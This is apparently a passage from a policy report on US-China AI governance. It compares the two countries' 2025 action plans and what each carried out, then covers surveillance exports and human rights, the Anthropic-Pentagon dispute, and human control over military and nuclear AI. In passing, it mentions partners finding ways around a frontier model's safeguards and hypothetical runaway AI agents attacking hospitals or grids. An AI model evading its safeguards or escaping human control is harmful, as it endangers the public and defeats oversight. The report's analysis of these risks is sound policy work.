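Beijing has a practical reason for connecting a bilateral AI deal to UN rules. It has told developing countries that a few powers should not decide the future of AI, and a private deal between the two strongest AI powers would exclude those countries. If China presents the deal as a contribution to UN rules, it can sign without appearing to abandon the countries whose support it wants. The Trump administration, by contrast, has told the UN that it totally rejects global governance of AI, so it does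 not want an agreement with Beijing to become the basis for a global rule.

The incident channel could raise this problem soon. For the channel to work well, the two sides would need to agree on which AI incidents are serious enough to report. If they wrote down a definition, Chinese diplomats could offer it as a model for every country at the next session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. American negotiators may therefore prefer to leave the definition loose or unwritten, even if they do not object to its content.

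## The two action plans of July 2025 compared

Both governments had already put many of these positions into action plans. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on 26 July.

### What kind of document each one is

The American plan is a work programme for the US government. It has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In each, the White House lists recommended actions and usually names the agencies that should carry them out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, while GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90. The plan is not law, but a president can order agencies to act on it. According to the administration's own site, *President Trump's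 AI Strategy and Action Plan*, Trump issued three executive orders on the day of its release, covering AI exports, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in the federal government.

Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points describe things that "we need to" do or "encourage", without naming a responsible agency or setting a budget or deadline.

It is also unclear who "we" are. The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the text, and the foreign ministry put it on its website. The text names no partners, although Liu (2025) credited it to "China and global partners" in *A new paradigm*, a commentary for China Daily, and Liang (2025) claimed in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* that it reflected broad international consensus. The foreign ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted in KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*, instead called it a reflection of "China's wisdom and contribution".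 It is safest to read the text as a statement of Chinese policy for foreign readers.

The American plan was written for federal agencies and the Chinese plan for an international audience, so a simple comparison is misleading. Officials had little reason to discuss poor countries' access to computing power in the American plan, or beating rivals in the Chinese one. China sets out its national ambitions in other documents. In 2017, for example, its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The part of the American plan closest to the Chinese one is its third pillar, which takes up only the last four of 23 pages.

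### Point by point

| Point | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Global dominance" in AI | AI as "an international public good" |
| Audience | US federal agencies | "All parties", including governments, companies, researchers and citizens |
| Named risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; theft of technology; backdoors in foreign models; faked evidence in court | Misuse; discrimination; threats to privacy and data security; energy and water use; a gap between rich and poor countries |
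| The other country | Names China in three passages, and otherwise refers to "adversaries" and "rivals" | Does not name the United States |
| Open-source models | Leading open models "founded on American values" | "Cross-border open-source communities" with safety guidelines |
| Infrastructure | Faster permits, a larger grid and chip factories in the United States | Clean power, networks and data centres worldwide, especially in the Global South |
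| Standards bodies | A place to "counter authoritarian influence" | More dialogue between national bodies, and a role for international ones and industry |
| Technology abroad | Exports to allies and partners; controls on adversaries | Joint laboratories, shared data, training and open-source resources |
| The UN | Appears once, in a list of bodies whose AI efforts the White House criticises | The "main channel" |
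| Enforcement | Named agencies; conditions on funding and purchasing; export controls and tariffs | None |

America's AI Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On that view, a country that comes second has to live with another country's rules. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan starts from the idea that AI is a public good, which economists define as something one person can use without leaving less for others. That description fits published model weights, which anyone can copy, but not chips or electricity, and the plan proposes no rule for sharing those.

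The two lists of risks hardly overlap. America's AI Action Plan focuses on misuse and on technology reaching adversaries. It also calls for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan includes discrimination, privacy and environmental harm, so its list is closer to Biden's than to Trump's.

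China's action plan leaves out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although TC260 had listed all three in its framework the year before. This is probably because the drafters were writing largely for developing countries, where access to AI is a more pressing problem than losing control of a frontier model. An American official who prepared for the talks by reading only this plan would underestimate how many concerns the two governments share.

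The White House did not name loss of control either. It came closest when discussing interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain a model's output and recommended research on "AI control systems". Its stated concern was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

The American plan's three passages on China cover testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, the rapid growth of China's electricity grid, and Chinese influence in international bodies. The first explains why CAISI measured political narratives in DeepSeek's models two months later. The White House also asked for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and reasoned that adversaries will soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models. Tests of American models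 are thus partly a way to forecast Chinese capabilities, which makes the results awkward to share with Beijing.

China's action plan uses milder language than the Chinese foreign ministry did in 2023, when the ministry opposed "unilateral coercive measures". The plan asks countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers", a phrase that covers export controls without mentioning them. It refers to national sovereignty twice, as a basic principle and in the passage on the UN, without defining what sovereignty allows a state to do. It has more on access, including the aim of helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".

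The White House complained that international bodies promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to argue harder within these bodies for rules that promote innovation. Two months later Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the American plan, went further and rejected global governance of AI altogether. In its own plan, China endorsed the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards and is one of the bodies named in the American plan.

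The White House offers the "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America’s AI alliance". The same pillar of its plan calls for stronger export controls, and for tariffs or other pressure on allies that sell adversaries technology American companies are not allowed to sell them. The Chinese plan sets no membership condition and lists no adversaries, but it calls for an open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources" and does not specify who decides what is sensitive. Either government could use that phrase to defend its own export controls.

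### Where the texts agree

Both governments support open models. The White House values them because start-ups can adapt them, researchers can study them, and organisations with confidential data can run them without sending the data to a supplier. China expects them to lower the cost of innovation and avoid duplicated investment. The Chinese text is more cautious about safety because it calls for guidelines for open-source communities, while the White House leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. In July 2025 the White House did not mention that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, although this has since become a central American concern about Chinese models.

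Both plans also call for governments to evaluate AI for risks. But the Chinese plan suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country rely on tests done in another. The White House wants CAISI to search adversaries' models for backdoors, so it would probably not accept China's assurance that a Chinese model was safe. The two governments could still compare testing methods, as Bessent now expects them to, without agreeing to accept each other's results.

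Both plans also cover responding to AI incidents. The American plan recommends measures for US agencies and companies, such as updating the government's instructions for handling cyberattacks. The Chinese plan calls for countries to share information on AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. The incident channel that Washington proposed in September 2026 is therefore closer to the Chinese plan than to the American one.

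Both plans oppose bias in AI, but they agree mostly in wording. The US plan calls for the government to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias" and lists diversity policies among the topics to remove from official guidance. The Chinese plan calls for eliminating discrimination and protecting the diversity of "human civilization". The two governments could easily write a joint statement against biased AI, but they would mean different things by it.

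### Winning and cooperating

Many readers have concluded that the American plan is competitive and the Chinese plan cooperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the American aim as global supremacy in a race with China. The administration used similar language in the White House (2025) announcement, where Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and wanted the world to keep running on American technology. Liu's and Liang's commentaries present the Chinese plan as a cooperative alternative.

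The objection is that both governments are promoting their own technology abroad. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the Chinese plan as reflecting an ambition to shape global governance as technological competition intensifies. The setting supports this, since the Shanghai conference was also a trade fair where, according to KBC, more than 800 companies showed 3,000 products and other innovations. The Chinese plan also lists sales meetings, which it calls "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", among the ways to help developing countries.

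The White House's case for open models contains the best argument for the objection. It says these models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". The same reasoning applies to Chinese models. A ministry that builds its services on a free Chinese model, and trains its staff with Chinese help, will probably find it easier to buy its next system from a Chinese company. China can benefit from this without asking for loyalty in its plan.

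Even so, the common reading is right about how each government treats its rival. The White House wants to deny China advanced chips and keep allies from supplying them, while nothing in the Chinese plan would exclude American companies. The common reading is less reliable about what other countries will get. The American offer is tied to an alliance but includes the world's best AI chips. China's offer is open to everyone but commits Beijing to nothing specific, so a developing country could reasonably prefer the American one.

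### What Washington has carried out

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked the public record up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The centre could not verify the other 33. It counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced the public document or programme required. Less had been achieved where progress depended on construction or on other governments. For instance, officials had chosen sites for data centres on federal land, but the centre found no finished data centres attributable to the plan.

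Work on exports has progressed further. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. The groups submitted 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and successful groups may receive government advocacy, financing and faster export licences. By 17 November the Commerce Department had selected the first 33 packages, and it planned to accept proposals for specific overseas opportunities from 30 November, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe on Sina.

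Selecting a package does not guarantee a sale, and by late August the Wilson Center had found no public financing commitment for any package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The largest recent agreement, between the US and Qatari governments, will allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

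Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, is the closest thing to the promised alliance. At its second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunities, according to the Wilson Center. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding signatories, but a founding agreement commits a country to more than a statement does.

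The administration has been less consistent on export controls. In the plan it wanted to deny adversaries advanced computing power, but Trump approved the H200 sales to China less than five months later. The November 2026 rule on remote access then went beyond the plan, which had not mentioned rented computing power. It also carried out the plan's idea of pressuring third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status under US export controls.

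The plan also called for tougher enforcement, and a recent case shows how relations with Beijing can hinder it. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that the investigation had begun in 2024. Even so, Trump openly treated good relations as a possible justification for delaying enforcement.

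The plan is most clearly out of date on the safety of frontier models. In July 2025 the White House treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to American companies. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest AI system after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chinese officials who wanted to compare testing methods in New York therefore had no public American text to work from.

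Whitford and Dress (2026) concluded in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to security problems had departed from the plan and created uncertainty for markets. The change has limits, because the administration still prefers agreements with companies to binding rules. It took that approach again in the industry accord of September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

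The US plan does not recommend talking to Beijing about AI. The regular dialogue and the incident channel both date from 2026, and the US officials negotiating them still work for an administration whose main AI strategy treats China as an adversary to outpace and contain.

### What Beijing has carried out

The Chinese plan sets no targets, so nobody could audit it in the same way. Its clearest success is at the UN. The plan called for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to begin work early, and both were operating within a year, though many other countries also supported them.

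Within China, TC260 added severity levels in September 2025 that fit the plan's call for "categorized and tiered management approaches". Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of strong models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This serves the plan's open-source aims, though the companies have commercial reasons to do it.

Much of the other follow-up consists of more plans. At the next Shanghai conference, on 17 July 2026, China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued a plan on international cooperation. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a second plan from the same day, which the industry ministry helped to guide. According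 to Fudan University, one of the second plan's initiatives repeats the 2025 call for open platforms to share good practice on AI safety. The cooperation plan is a firmer commitment than the 2025 text in one respect, because identifiable government departments issued it and could be responsible for the results.

Some of China's later actions are hard to reconcile with its plan. After calling the UN the main channel for AI governance, Beijing founded its own AI organisation outside it. It also announced rare-earth controls, since suspended, less than three months after asking countries to remove technology barriers. Beijing could argue that the controls are consistent with the plan, which promised an open flow only of non-sensitive technology resources.

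## Human rights, surveillance and democratic values

American politicians often accuse China of using AI for authoritarian ends, a charge that merges complaints like those in the White House's action plan about surveillance standards and Communist Party talking points. The charge contains three complaints: the Chinese state uses AI to repress people in China, Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to other governments, and Chinese chatbots carry state censorship to users abroad. Different people suffer in each case, and the evidence is much better for some complaints than for others.

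### Repression in Xinjiang

The complaint about repression inside China mostly concerns Xinjiang, a north-western region where Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities live. In October 2019, during Trump's first term, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under a licence. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

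According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a committee of officials from several departments decided that the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" them. The committee linked all 28 organisations to a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance". After the listing, supplying them with any item covered by US export rules required a licence, and officials were to refuse most applications by default. Removing an organisation takes a unanimous committee vote, so a trade negotiator cannot easily offer removal as a concession, though a president could press the departments to agree.

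The committee needed only reasonable cause to believe the accusation, and the published rule does not give the facts behind it. Better evidence comes from outside the US government. Earlier in 2019, Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, had taken apart a phone app used by the Xinjiang police and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious violations in Xinjiang, possibly including crimes against humanity. It is harder to tell how much of the repression depended on AI, because the police also used checkpoints, informers and ordinary databases.

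### Surveillance technology sold abroad

The best evidence on exports comes from a paper by economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 deals in surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. The economists started from a list of sources compiled by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, searched company websites and news reports for more, and had people check each deal. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 deals and American companies in 215, a smaller gap than the American complaint suggests.

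American and Chinese sellers differed more in who bought from them than in how many deals they made. Mature democracies made an average of 2.4 deals each with American sellers and 1.6 with Chinese ones. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 0.8 with American sellers and 2.2 with Chinese ones.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether governments buy Chinese surveillance AI simply because they already buy other things from China. They compared these deals with China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and found that those exports did not lean toward undemocratic buyers. They also found that in autocracies and weak democracies, but not in mature democracies, purchases of Chinese surveillance AI rose in years of political unrest and coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

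The economists counted deals, so a small pilot project gets the same weight as a national camera network. American companies may also avoid disclosing sales to autocrats, although the results hardly changed when the economists excluded American exports. A list of deals also can't show what the police did with the equipment. The timing of the deals is consistent with repression, but unrest can also bring crime that any government would want to police.

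Beraja and colleagues attribute part of China's advantage to its government's demand for surveillance. They argue that police purchases at home helped Chinese companies develop products they later sold abroad. That would give Washington a reason to treat repression in Xinjiang as more than an internal Chinese matter.

### Censorship in exported models

The complaint about chatbots has the least evidence. It rests mainly on CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models, which recorded the models' answers but did not measure whether anyone believed them. The harm is also easier to avoid than surveillance, since people outside China who distrust a Chinese chatbot can use a different one, while Uyghurs in Kashgar cannot opt out of the cameras. But chatbots could affect many more people, some of whom will not know that the answers follow a political line.

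### What Washington still raises

Biden raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong with Xi in person at Woodside in November 2023, according to the White House readout. His officials were less specific in the AI talks at Geneva, where they complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. That phrase could cover surveillance but doesn't mention it.

The Trump administration's published accounts of its 2026 summits contain much less. The White House's fact sheet on the May summit in Beijing, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not contain the words "human rights", "surveillance", "censorship" or "democracy". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what the White House and the Chinese government each published about the AI dialogue in September. Neither passage mentions rights, surveillance or democracy, nor does the list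 of subjects that Bessent gave after the New York talks.

Trump's officials may still have raised human rights in private, even though the May fact sheet does not mention them. The fact sheet also omits AI, although the two presidents had agreed to new AI talks. NTD's *Key Takeaways From Trump's China Visit* reports that Trump and his team discussed human rights and wrongful detentions in Beijing, but NTD is a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government and gives no details of what they said.

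Congress has been more outspoken. Days before the Beijing summit, both houses urged Trump to seek the release of six people detained in China. One was Gulshan Abbas, whose sister Rushan is a Uyghur activist in the United States. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026), the summit brought no immediate progress, and neither government mentioned human rights in its statements afterwards. Congress's commission on China is still examining the spread of censorship and surveillance technology.

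The administration has cut back its human rights work more generally. Inkstick's *Deteriorating US Democracy Puts Global Order at Risk*, a summary of a Human Rights Watch report, notes that the administration withdrew from the UN Human Rights Council and weakened the State Department's human rights offices. In 2025, the department's yearly human rights reports shrank to about a third their previous length. China Daily's *US annual human rights circus show exposes its hypocrisy and political bias* (2025) mocked the cuts, so Beijing has not responded favourably to Washington's reduced criticism.

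Trump's own Commerce Department made the 2019 listings, so the contrast is not simply between Trump and Biden. The present administration also still talks about values. In its action plan, the White House wanted AI systems built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind", and Kratsios offers foreign buyers models free of political orthodoxy. In both cases the audience was American agencies or potential customers. The administration uses democratic values more to sell American AI than to criticise Beijing in the talks.

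### China's replies

Chinese officials reply first that a government's treatment of its own people is an internal affair. Xi made this point gently in Washington on 25 September, saying that the two countries have different "social systems and development paths" but that their peoples share a wish for a better life, as quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Beijing applies this principle inconsistently, since it publishes a regular report on human rights violations in the United States.

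China applies the same principle to exports, defending the buyer's right to choose. In August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told the United States to stop interfering with "sovereign nations' right to independently choose cooperation partners" and said that Chinese technology companies strictly obey local law, according to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026). This is a reasonable answer to an American official who wants a Latin American government to buy from someone else, but it does not protect people whose government bought the cameras to watch them, because local law may allow that surveillance.

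Beijing also argues that development is a human right, and the first one a poor country needs. In a December 2016 white paper, the State Council Information Office ranked subsistence and development as the primary, basic human rights. On this view, China has done more for human rights by ending extreme poverty than its critics have with their complaints, and a cheap camera system that makes a city safer for business also helps. But under Article 6 of the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, all human rights are indivisible, so development does not come first. The article also calls for states to remove obstacles to development that result from a failure to observe civil and political rights.

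Chinese officials most readily reply with a charge of double standards. After defending Chinese companies, Lin accused the United States of "tapping, surveillance, and cyber-attacks" across Latin America and the Caribbean. In September 2026, after the CIA's deputy director called Chinese companies in fields such as AI legitimate targets for espionage, China's commerce ministry pointed out that Washington had long accused its trading partners of stealing secrets. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) carried the statement nine days before the New York talks.

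Beijing can also draw on criticism from within the United States. In April 2026 a group of US organisations sent the UN Human Rights Council a submission, which the Center for Constitutional Rights published as *Escalating Authoritarianism in the United States* (2026). It updated an earlier submission on the use of surveillance to stifle dissent. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration’s Pervasive Attacks on Rights* (2026) described a "dangerous slide toward authoritarianism".

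American spying does not weaken the evidence about Xinjiang, so the double-standards reply does not defend China's conduct there. The reply is more effective as a challenge to Washington's standing to complain, particularly with countries that American agencies have spied on. But the two systems treat their critics differently. The American groups could publish their accusations and take them to the UN. When the Chinese activist Cao Shunli tried to travel to a human rights course in Geneva in 2013, police detained her at the airport in Beijing, and she died the following year after months in custody.

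### The Anthropic dispute

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gave China a new example in early 2026. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models without the company's restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic and Pentagon Clash* reports that Anthropic refused to drop two of them, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

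ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* points out the irony that Washington built its AI export controls on the premise that democracies develop AI differently from autocracies, then punished a company for refusing uses that Washington had warned China would pursue. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, also thought the episode put American credibility at risk. The episode shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier set limits on its use of AI, but not that it was carrying out or planning mass surveillance of Americans.

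Chinese officials have made limited use of the dispute. Asked on 11 March about the Pentagon's demand, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. His answer, as given in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), mentions neither Anthropic nor surveillance. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) made its own connection between his remarks and the blacklisting of Anthropic. Earlier in March, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning had accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military aims. According to MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026), she was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI to probe China's power grid.

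The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found Chinese analysts asking how far anyone can trust American AI if the US government can compel access to it. Washington has long asked the same about Chinese companies. One scholar quoted by Fudan University did address mass surveillance, but was less concerned about rights than about models like Claude being too unreliable for it.

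Anthropic publicly refused the US government and then sued it. Chinese officials probably avoid the surveillance issue because praising that refusal would invite reporters to ask which Chinese company could do the same. ChinaTalk notes that companies in China must hand over user data when the government asks.

### Whether to raise rights in talks about AI risk

If American negotiators raise human rights, Beijing may end talks about dangers that both countries face, but staying silent may look like acceptance of how China uses AI.

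People who want to leave human rights out of the AI talks can point to other talks that Beijing has broken off over sovereignty. It suspended talks on climate and some military matters in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. If the AI dialogue collapsed over Xinjiang, no one detained there would be freed, and the two governments might lose a way to warn each other when runaway AI agents attack hospitals or power grids. He Lifeng is also the wrong person to persuade, because he handles trade, not policing. Washington can press Beijing on rights in other ways, including sanctions and meetings between the presidents.

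This is a good argument for keeping human rights off one agenda, provided that officials raise them elsewhere. In 2026 there has been little public sign that they do. Radio Free Asia's *As Xi lands in Washington, Uyghurs and Tibetans press Trump* (2026) reported that, before Xi's September visit, Uyghur and Tibetan exile groups were still asking Trump to confront him.

Beijing has often kept talking when Washington has raised human rights, which supports continuing to raise them. Washington announced the Xinjiang listings on 7 October 2019, and four days later Trump announced the outline of a trade deal with China. Xi agreed to talks on AI despite Biden's complaints at Woodside. Beijing suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 in response to American actions over Taiwan, not to criticism of its human rights record. The risk that such criticism will disrupt talks is real, but advocates of silence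 tend to overstate it. Congress's China commission argues in its *2025 Annual Report Executive Summary* (2025) that upholding rights also serves American interests by helping to keep technology "freer" and reducing Beijing's leverage.

Discussing values also has a practical purpose. TC260 counts threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI. A Chinese official could therefore use the incident channel to report a wave of AI-written posts about Tiananmen and ask for help finding whoever produced them, who might be a dissident with family in China. Cooperation against misuse often involves identifying users, so American officials need to decide in advance which requests they will refuse.

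American negotiators could avoid mentioning Xinjiang by proposing to define an "AI incident" as an attack, an accident or a loss of control, and to exclude the expression of political opinions. Beijing would probably not sign that, since it regards such expression as a security threat. The United States could still state the exclusion in its own readout, which doesn't need China's consent.

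## Human control and military AI

Unlike free expression, human control over AI is a principle that both the United States and China are willing to put in their own readouts. It means that people keep authority over what an AI system does. The two governments disagree about which systems it covers and when a person has to be involved.

### The Lima statement

The most specific joint commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words. They also promised to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner", but did not say what would count as imprudent.

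The two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons rules out letting a computer decide to use one. It does not specify which human must decide, so a decision by a general with delegated authority would satisfy it. It covers only the decision itself, not supporting systems such as the sensors that detect an attack, the software that recommends a response and the network that carries the order. Because the presidents promised only to "maintain" human control, neither had to change anything.

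In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a similar promise at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed to a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrower wording may have made his agreement possible, although China could have had other reasons for not endorsing the Seoul text, which covered much more than nuclear weapons.

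Trump and Xi could have brought Russia into the Lima commitment on 19 November 2026, when they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders agreed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarised their other points of agreement as UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. AI does not appear in that summary, so the Lima commitment still seems to cover only the United States and China.

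### The American standard

The main American text on weapons in general is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

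American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and how a military uses it. They also preferred "judgment" to "control" because controlling a weapon directly doesn't ensure a good decision about using it. A soldier can steer a drone by hand while knowing almost nothing about the people in the building it is about to hit. A commander who has studied an enemy radar station may make a better decision than that soldier, even when using a missile that finds the station by itself. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the facts stay the same after launch. The commander's earlier judgment no longer helps if a bus full of civilians then stops beside the radar station.

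Most of the Pentagon's safeguards apply before a weapon is used. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

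None of this bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. When Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, it was therefore asking for a limit that is not in US policy.

### The Chinese criteria

China's position at the UN sounds stricter because it calls for a ban. In a July 2022 working paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, China said states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

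| Characteristic | What China means by it | What would take a weapon off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | It only jams, blinds sensors or damages software |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | An operator approves one step |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A working recall command |
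| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | Software that picks out military targets |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | A model that stays fixed after training |

China presented these five characteristics as the shared features of one class of weapon, so a weapon must have all of them to be unacceptable. A lethal drone that nobody can recall, and that keeps learning in ways its makers did not foresee, would still fall outside the ban if it could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. China added that the list was not exhaustive, which makes the ban narrower because a weapon must also have any further characteristics.

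Probably no military would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it could attack its own side. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little. China's best answer is the precedent it suggested, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned a weapon before armies depended on it. But those lasers were a practical weapon that some militaries were developing.

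China's description of acceptable weapons shows what Chinese diplomats mean by control. These weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they are always under human control, which includes people being able to suspend them at any time. The American directive is mostly about the judgment someone makes before using force, while the Chinese paper puts more weight on whether someone can still intervene afterwards.

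Chinese military spokesmen leave out these details when they criticise the United States. On 24 September 2026, the day Xi was at the White House, a reporter asked the defence ministry's Jiang Bin about the US military's reported use of AI in its operations. According to Sina, he replied that humans must lead military uses of AI, and that weapon systems must always be under human control and follow international rules. Taken literally, his statement would prohibit far more weapons than the five criteria do.

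### The declarations and summits

Outside the UN, governments have also tried to agree on principles for military AI, mainly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | February 2023, revised that November | 58 countries by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
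| Blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China endorsed only the text from The Hague, which was the most general. Countries there agreed that humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when militaries use AI, but they did not define a required level of control.

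The US-led declaration asks states to have senior officials oversee military AI that could have serious consequences, to train the people who use it, and to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The ability to switch a system off is close to China's own standard for an acceptable weapon, so China's refusal to endorse the declaration is probably also about how it was made. Washington wrote the text and then invited other governments to join, while Beijing wants such rules to be made through the UN. The American drafters included human control over nuclear weapons in the February 2023 version but removed it before November, so endorsing the declaration today does not commit a country to the one point that Biden and Xi later settled in Lima.

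In A Coruña, the United States and China both declined to sign the declaration, the first time since The Hague that they had taken the same position. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. US policy already includes both, so the US decision not to sign reflects the Trump administration's attitude to international texts more than its attitude to weapons.

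### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Nine months later, Bessent announced what sounded like a larger agreement than the one in Lima. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans "always" to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A little later, he said the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported.

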